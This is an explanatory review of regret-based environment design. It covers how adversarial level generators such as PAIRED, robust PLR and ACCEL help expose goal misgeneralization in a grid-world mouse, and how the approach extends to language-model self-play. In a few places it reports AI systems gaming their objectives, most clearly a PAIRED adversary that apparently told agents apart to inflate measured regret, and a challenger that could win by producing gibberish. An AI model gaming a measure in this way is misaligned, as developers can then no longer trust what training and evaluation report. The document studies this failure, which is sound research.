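Suppose there are two levels, one with ten chests and one with three, and the best achievable return in each is close to 3. In the level with ten chests, the mouse usually opens two and once opened three, so its estimated regret is about 1. In the level with three chests, it always opens one, so its best return equals its average return and its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is nearly 2. The adversary therefore picks the level with ten chests, where hoarding keys does little harm.

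ACCEL makes this worse by editing the levels it picks. The edits don't change the number of chests, so the edited copies also have ten, and they compete for places in the buffer. Robust PLR doesn't make edited copies, and the bias affected it less.

New levels have a further disadvantage. The trainer runs the mouse for 128 steps at a time, which is also the maximum episode length. A mouse that runs out of time has therefore had only one attempt, so its best return equals its average return. Its estimated regret in a new level is then zero, however many chests it missed.

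ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in the same task, with the same edits, when it used the exact solver, so the estimator caused the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a second agent, as PAIRED does, or with a value function. Mead and colleagues' later estimator, maximized negative advantage, did well in mazes with a key and a locked door, but those tests measured success in hand-designed mazes, not whether the agent pursued a wrong goal.

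### Was the mouse lost or misled?

A low return on the test levels could mean that the mouse was incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for both.

In the two cheese tasks, every method did well on non-distinguishing levels, whatever the training mixture. The researchers then scored the same agents on the wrong goal in the test levels, although no agent had been rewarded for it. Agents that missed the cheese tended to reach the corner or the dish instead, which is good evidence that they could still navigate but were heading for the wrong place.

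The evidence is weaker for keys and chests, where there is no equally clear wrong goal to score. The researchers measured how many keys the mouse carried on average, because opening three chests takes only three keys. Agents with low returns tended to carry more. But a mouse can also carry more keys because it picks them up by accident when it walks over them, or because it has trouble reaching the chests and so keeps its keys longer.

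### Does longer training help?

Domain randomization might catch up with longer training, because the agent would meet more distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish task, the one where domain randomization had done best, by extending training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps.

At a share of 0.001, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped going for the dish as they trained for longer. The extra training helped less as the share fell further. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did worse than most of the regret-based methods had after 200 million.

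Domain randomization may have failed to recover at a share of 0.0001 because the mouse met too few mazes with the cheese and dish apart. It met about 1,200 of them in 1,500 million steps. At a share of 0.001, it had already met about 1,600 after 200 million steps and was still making the mistake. The result therefore doesn't rule out recovery at the lower share with longer training, but it does show that learning from rare levels is very slow when they turn up only by chance.

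### Edits that can move the cheese

The main experiments restricted ACCEL's edits so that the researchers could control how rare distinguishing levels were. They also tried three other kinds of edit:

| Version | What the edits can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | Never change the type of level | Better than the next two |
| Mixed | Sometimes reset the type of level at random, at the original share | Between the main version and the next one |
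| Always reset | Reset the type of level at random every time, at the original share | Worse than the main version |
| Unrestricted | Place the cheese anywhere, or make either keys or chests scarce | Filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even at a share of 0 |

If the original share is 0.0001, the "always reset" version turns nearly every edited off-corner maze back into a corner maze. ACCEL then loses most of its ability to multiply the rare off-corner mazes it finds, and its results were worse. The main version's restriction therefore had a benefit as well as a drawback, because no edit could turn an off-corner maze back into a corner maze.

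With unrestricted edits, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal even when the generator never produced a distinguishing level. The buffer filled with distinguishing levels under the sampled estimator too, including in keys and chests, where about half of all edited levels had scarce chests. But a developer who had thought to let edits move the cheese could have randomized its position instead, as with the coin in CoinRun.

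### How much does the mouse's eyesight matter?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately marked the dish with six grids to encourage agents to learn the wrong goal. As they increased the number of grids from 1 to 24, domain randomization became much more likely to learn that goal. With a single grid, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly resistant even when the cheese and dish were rarely apart in training.

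So the 1% threshold for domain randomization in the dish task depends partly on how the researchers encoded the maze. The regret-based methods performed about equally well however many grids marked the dish, and the adversary picked distinguishing levels at about the same rate. This fits the theory, in which regret depends on what the mouse does and not on which features led it to make the mistake.

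### Blind spots

The main results are averages over 256 test levels, whereas the theorem limits the worst case. A mouse could do well on average and still ignore the cheese when it is in a few particular places. To look for such places, the researchers put the cheese on each of 122 squares of one maze in turn, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed.

Agents succeeded on more squares with more advanced methods and with higher shares. But some agents had **blind spots**, squares where they failed to get the cheese despite succeeding on most others. An agent with a blind spot has high regret in the corresponding maze, so it hasn't reached a minimax regret policy. These maps come from only one of the eight training runs for each setting, so they show that blind spots occur but not how common they are.

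The restricted edits may contribute to the problem. They change the walls around the cheese but never move the cheese. At a share of 0.00001, ACCEL's generator supplies about 16 off-corner mazes in a full run, so during training the cheese appears in at most about 16 of the 168 squares outside the corner. ACCEL with the exact solver still did well at that share, so its network must have learned something about cheese in general from a few positions.

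A further experiment tested this kind of generalization directly by restricting off-corner cheese to a small region around the corner in training, then placing it anywhere in the maze at test time. Regret-based methods, using the sampled estimator, still found the useful levels and in some cases learned to fetch distant cheese. Domain randomization did badly at every region size. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so small differences between the regret-based methods mean little.

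### What happened with maximin return

Maximin return offers no protection when some mazes are unsolvable, for the reasons given in the previous section. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this by changing the score in robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL so that the adversary looked for low return instead of high regret.

The resulting agents did badly on both distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels, in the corner task and in keys and chests, so they hadn't learned even the wrong goal competently. The adversaries quickly filled their buffers with levels in which the mouse earned no reward. The researchers think this left the mouse with nothing to learn from, which would stop training even in mazes that another policy could solve.

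For most training mixtures in the corner task, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated corner mazes. The proportion in the buffer fell to about 50% at one end of the range of mixtures. The paper gives the share at that end as 0, but the same sentence describes what happens as the share increases, so the correct value is probably 1.

The proposed explanation also fits a share of 1. A corner square has two neighbors, and both are walls in one maze out of 16. An interior square has four, and all are walls in one maze out of 256. Cheese away from the corner is therefore sealed off less often, and only about 7% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese away from the corner are unsolvable. A return-minimizing adversary has fewer unsolvable mazes to collect when the cheese is away from the corner in most mazes.

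### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments give stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than success rates alone would. The adversary picked more of the relevant levels, and the agents trained on them and then pursued the right goal. When a biased estimator stopped the adversary from picking those levels, the benefit disappeared.

Robust PLR and ACCEL used more computation than domain randomization, although the number of training steps was equal. They use additional steps to score levels, and their settings imply about three times as many simulated steps in total. Their runs took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese tasks, and 110 minutes instead of 60 in keys and chests. Extra computing time does not explain their advantage in the dish task, because the longer runs there included 1,500 million steps of domain randomization, which would take about five hours. The corner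 task and keys and chests had no such test, so some of the advantage there could come from the extra computing time.

The strongest results also depend on the exact solver. A developer without one would have to rely on something like the sampled estimator, which worked in the two simple tasks but failed in the most complicated one. This is discouraging for harder problems, where sampling will find the best achievable return by chance even less often.

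All three tasks are small grid worlds with a reward that is correct in every level. The researchers knew the wrong goal in advance and built the level generators around it. This let them measure the effect precisely, but the results don't show how well the method finds a wrong goal that nobody has thought of. They also compared only three training methods, which did not include learnability.

The same team developed the theory, designed the tasks and ran the tests. One member, Michael Dennis, was also lead author on the paper that introduced PAIRED. Such overlap is common in machine learning and is no reason to distrust the results, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would make the evidence much stronger. A brief search in October 2026 found none.

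### Other remedies

Regret-based training needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels. Several other proposals try to make do with less.

One approach is to influence which goal the network tends to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace, which investigates giving the agent a description of its task in ordinary language. If the input includes "get the cheese", the network may be less likely to learn to go to the corner instead, even when both goals earn the same reward. This depends on whether the network has learned what the words mean from data in which cheese and corners don't always appear together.

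*Inner alignment via superpowers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving the agent extra abilities in simulation, such as teleporting, walking through walls or moving the coin it is supposed to collect. A mouse that could summon the cheese would get its reward sooner that way than by walking to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner would then require different behavior even when the cheese is in the corner, so the reward could favor the right goal. However, the developer has to program these abilities into the simulator and could use the same access to vary the levels. The post treats varying the levels as too simple a solution, but regret-based training at least automates the search for variations that matter.

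Another option is to let the agent ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh et al., 2024) studies agents that can ask an expert for the best action in an unfamiliar situation, at a penalty. However, a distinguishing level may not look unfamiliar, so the agent may not ask. An off-corner maze differs from a corner maze in the position of one mark, while the walls differ in every maze and matter much less to the goal.

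A planning agent could instead check its own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets and use a learned estimator to reject bad ones. It argues that reducing false beliefs about which targets are feasible should also reduce goal misgeneralization, though solving that problem was not the work's aim. A feasibility check alone wouldn't help the mouse much, because the corner is usually a feasible target.

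Developers can also look for the wrong goal after training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Its case study uses a small grid world in which the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The tree shows that the agent has learned rules that work for this one layout but has not learned to avoid lava and reach the goal wherever they are. The mouse's observation in the corner task consists of 675 yes-or-no values, so a tree that handled every maze would probably be much harder to read. After finding the problem, the developer would still need further training levels, or some other source of information, to teach the agent the intended goal.

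## Does regret-based environment design extend to larger agents and language models?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based training only in small grid worlds. Other researchers have used adaptive environment design with larger agents and, more recently, with language models. Their level generators use different objectives, and the guarantee against wrong goals applies only to regret. Some generators select levels with high estimated regret, some select levels with high learnability (which peaks when the agent succeeds half the time), and some select levels where the agent fails most.

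### Websites, 3D games and physics puzzles

In 2021, *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* extended PAIRED's approach from mazes to websites. The adversary assembled pages from parts such as menus and form fields. Its reward was an estimate of regret, based on the difference between the scores of agents that tried to use the pages.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) learned to solve unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world within minutes. Its training tasks were selected from an enormous generated collection, partly with a version of PLR whose scores approximated regret. Kinetix (2024) introduced a simulator for two-dimensional physics puzzles and trained a single agent on randomly generated ones, using learnability instead of regret to select them. It then tested the agent on hand-designed puzzles.

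*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* applies estimated regret to games with opponents. One of its methods, MAESTRO, trains agents for laser tag and car racing, where the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. The level and the opponent that each have the highest average regret may not produce the highest regret together, so MAESTRO keeps a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each opponent.

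Another method, MADRID, uses regret to test an agent after training. It searched simulated football for starting positions in which a strong agent, TiZero, did worse than a reference policy. It sorted these positions by the ball's location on a grid of 160 areas so that the search would find varied weaknesses. One weakness it found involved the offside rule.

### COvolve: minimizing success

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had a language model, GPT-5.2, write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. Each round has four steps:

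1. GPT-5.2 writes several policies for the newest environment, and the most successful one joins a list.
2. Every policy on the list plays every environment so far, with 100 episodes per pair.
3. A calculation finds the mixture of policies whose lowest success rate across these environments is as high as possible.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several variations of the newest environment, and the one where the mixture succeeds least often joins the collection.

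Suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time in environment 1 and 20% in environment 2, while a new policy succeeds 30% of the time in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2. The new policy's worst success rate is 30%. Using the old policy in 5 out of every 12 episodes and the new policy in the other 7 raises the worst rate to 55%, since the average success rate is then 55% in both environments.

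COvolve's environment designer maximizes the agent's failure rate, not its regret. If a perfect policy would always succeed, regret equals the failure rate, so the two objectives agree. Sygkounas and colleagues try to ensure this by making the designer use hand-written functions that keep each environment feasible. In their driving simulator, however, other drivers may brake abruptly or run red lights. If this makes some collisions unavoidable, the environment with the lowest success rate may not be the one with the highest regret. The paper suggests minimax regret as a future replacement for the hand-written functions.

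The mixture performed better than the newest policy on old environments. On three standard maze tasks outside the generated collection, both had a perfect score. In an unfamiliar town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71 and the newest policy 0.62, while choosing evenly among all the policies scored 0.13. These are averages of only two runs, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.62 is weak evidence that the mixture is better.

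The intermediate environments did matter. When GPT-5.2 tried to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, it consistently failed.

### Dreaming in Code: choosing levels by learnability

In *Dreaming in Code*, Mitsides and colleagues also used a language model to write environments, but they trained a neural network to play in them. The game was Craftax, in which a player gathers resources, makes equipment and fights monsters.

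The generator, Qwen3-235B, received no further training. The trainer picked an earlier level, gave the generator the agent's performance on it, and prompted it for a new version. The generator described the new level in words and then wrote the code, which could change the terrain, starting equipment, combat rules and goal.

Learnability determined which earlier levels to modify and which to replay. The generator could modify a level if the agent solved it at least half the time but solved every existing variation less than a quarter of the time. For example, one level gave the agent workstations and supplies for making iron armor. Once the agent could make the armor reliably, the generator removed some of these. The agent also spent 20% of its steps in the unmodified game.

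After 2 billion steps, the agent's average return on 1,024 unseen worlds was 48.55. An agent with the same architecture and no curriculum scored 41.59. Domain randomization, PLR and sampling for learnability did no better than that, possibly because they could choose only among random terrain layouts. Mitsides and colleagues also tested weaker versions of their method:

| Version | Average return |
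|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Starting levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Generator with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Generator with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Generator can change only the goal | 42.82 |
| Generator sees neither earlier levels nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Performance fell most when the generator could not reshape the world and when the agent's progress was hidden. Choosing the starting levels by learnability added only about 2 points, but it mattered late in the game. The agent defeated the gnome warrior in 14.7% of episodes with the full method, and in 0.6% when the trainer chose starting levels at random. None of these experiments used regret as the score.

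### Levels inside a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action. Once the model has learned from recordings, an agent can train inside its predictions instead of in a simulator. *Imagined Autocurricula* did this for seven Procgen video games, using recordings of expert, mediocre and random play. Each level is a starting situation from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine.

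The trainer replays levels with PLR and scores them with a variant of positive value loss, so it favors levels with high estimated regret. The variant counts each increase in the agent's predicted return and ignores decreases. Suppose the predicted return rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the agent picks up a key, and the agent then fails. Ignoring discounting, ordinary positive value loss is zero for this episode because it ended worse than predicted, but the variant still counts the rise of 0.5.

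The paper reports better performance on unseen levels than earlier methods. But a world model can be wrong about the reward as well as the scenery, because another network predicts the reward from the same recordings. If that network predicts a reward the real game would not give, the agent does better than expected and the level's score goes up. The trainer would then replay the faulty level until the agent learned to expect the false reward.

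The recordings also limit which wrong goals the method could expose. If the coin were at the right end of every recorded CoinRun level, the world model would have little basis for generating levels with the coin elsewhere.

### Language models that set tasks for each other

Language model training can also be set up as a game in which one player proposes tasks and another solves them. Each prompt then corresponds to a level, and the model's way of responding is its policy.

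*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind, called eva. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and a separate model that predicts human preferences scores them. One version of eva estimates regret as the best score minus the average, so four responses that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 give an estimate of 0.4. Another version subtracts the worst score instead of the average. The trainer then samples prompts in proportion to their estimated regret, generates variations on them and trains the model on the results.

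Ye and colleagues applied eva to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, the model's win rate rose from 52.6% to 62.4% with one training algorithm and from 51.6% to 60.1% with another. The version of eva that updated prompts throughout training did about as well as ordinary training on six times as many human-written prompts. The tests measured response quality, not whether the model had learned a wrong goal.

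Eva has the same blind spot as other estimators that rely on the agent's own successes. This is easiest to see for tasks with a right or wrong answer, worth 1 or 0. The table shows the average estimate with four responses per task, for tasks that a perfect model would always solve:

| Chance of a correct response | True regret | Best score minus average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
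| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With only two responses, the average regret estimate would be exactly p(1 − p), which is learnability. A method designed to maximize regret can therefore select tasks by something close to learnability. The match is only approximate for Eva, because its preference scores aren't limited to 0 and 1.

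Many other systems reward the proposer for the solver's failure. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces this design to a 2021 robotics project at OpenAI, in which one agent set tasks and earned a reward when the other failed. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a challenger and a solver play a zero-sum game. The challenger could win by producing gibberish, so training penalizes straying too far from the original model's language.

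In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model uses summaries of its own failures to redesign the generator of its next training environments. The paper warns that simply maximizing difficulty could leave the model with nothing to learn from.

A task may have the right difficulty and still not improve the skills that the developer wants, and *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that success rates can't reveal this. It computes how training on the task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer if this change is in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. This objective is neither regret nor learnability, and it requires the developer to supply the reference problems.

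*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) adjusts how often a language model trains on each of several data sources to improve its results on the source where it performs worst. Regret in this paper resembles regret in bandit theory, which measures a learning algorithm's shortfall over many steps rather than the model's shortfall on a particular prompt.

### What changes with larger tasks?

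The mouse's simulator has a huge but finite number of mazes, and the theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a finite set. A language model that writes environments as code has no such natural limit. In practice, the adversary can use only the environments that the model is likely to write, and nobody can list those in advance, so a guarantee over "all allowed levels" is hard to interpret.

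Having many levels also doesn't ensure variety. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which can generate about 99 billion research tasks for AI agents, such as designing a loss function for an image classifier. About 98% of these tasks belong to one of its 14 research areas, so uniform sampling would rarely choose the others. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the area first, then a task within it.

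DiscoGen also shows how hard it can be to define the best achievable result, because nobody knows the best possible loss function, whereas a shortest-path algorithm can find the best route through a maze. A trainer could instead compare the agent with the standard algorithm that DiscoGen supplies for each task, which gives a lower bound on regret. This comparison would be informative for now, because the standard algorithms were rated higher overall than all three language models that Goldie and colleagues tested. Once agents routinely beat the standard algorithms, it would no longer show where they could improve.

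Measuring even the agent's own performance can take a lot of compute. One attempt at a DiscoGen task can involve training several machine-learning models, and completion times vary by orders of magnitude. COvolve has a milder version of the problem. After 20 rounds, its table has 400 pairs of policies and environments, which take 40,000 episodes to evaluate. A trainer with a fixed compute budget would have to consider how much compute each level takes as well as its regret, but the minimax regret objective ignores compute.

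Goldie and colleagues propose adaptive curricula for DiscoGen but have so far sampled tasks at random. Using 30 tasks instead of one to improve an agent's instructions raised its rating from 965 to 1,067 on new tasks in familiar areas, and from 983 to 1,024 in held-out areas. The uncertainty ranges for the held-out areas overlap.

### Do more capable models make better adversaries?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to work better as AI improves, because more capable adversaries should find more of the rare levels that expose a wrong goal.

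Experiments with generated environments offer some indirect support. In Craftax, the agent's return rose with the size of the language model that wrote the levels. When Sygkounas and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4.1, COvolve produced simpler environments and weaker policies. But GPT-4.1 wrote both, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better adversary. Neither experiment maximized regret or tested for wrong goals.

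The main objection is that an adversary maximizes *measured* regret, which can be high because the agent fails at the intended task, because the reward is wrong, or because the estimate is poor. A better search finds more of all three. Suppose one level in a million has a faulty reward that makes measured regret very high. An adversary that checks 1,000 random levels has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an adversary that checks a million has a 63% chance. The same figures apply to an equally rare genuine failure, so a better search alone doesn't favor genuine failures.

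Adversaries have already exploited flaws in the regret estimate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from the original PAIRED project in which the adversary applied forces to two simulated agents. It appeared to tell them apart, and it pushed the agent being trained noticeably harder than the antagonist, which increased the gap between their returns without revealing any lack of skill. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. In the keys and chests task, a biased estimator also did more harm under ACCEL than under robust PLR, because ACCEL's search is more flexible.

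Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward, so faulty rewards don't contradict their theorem, but they do weaken the prediction that regret-based training will become safer as models improve. A more capable model would plausibly also be better at checking rewards before training begins, but if it checks levels it wrote itself, it may overlook the errors it made when writing them.

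I think the prediction is most credible where a program can verify success independently, as in a maze or a formal proof, and least credible where another neural network supplies the reward, as in eva. If four responses to a prompt are equally good but the preference model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best score will exceed the average by about 0.1. Eva's estimated regret is then above zero even though the model has nothing to improve, and eva will generate more prompts like that one.

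### Do large developers use regret?

DeepMind used approximate regret to help select training tasks for its Adaptive Agent. For language models, a search in October 2026 found only one example, eva, of a large developer reporting that it chose training tasks by estimated regret. The search did not cover the technical reports and system cards that developers publish with their models, so there may be others. Eva was a research experiment on a model that Google had already trained, so it doesn't show that Google uses regret to train its main products.

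According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, an adversarial search method called Rainbow Teaming helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. It evolves a varied collection of prompts that elicit undesirable responses, but it doesn't estimate regret, which is how much better another policy could have done.
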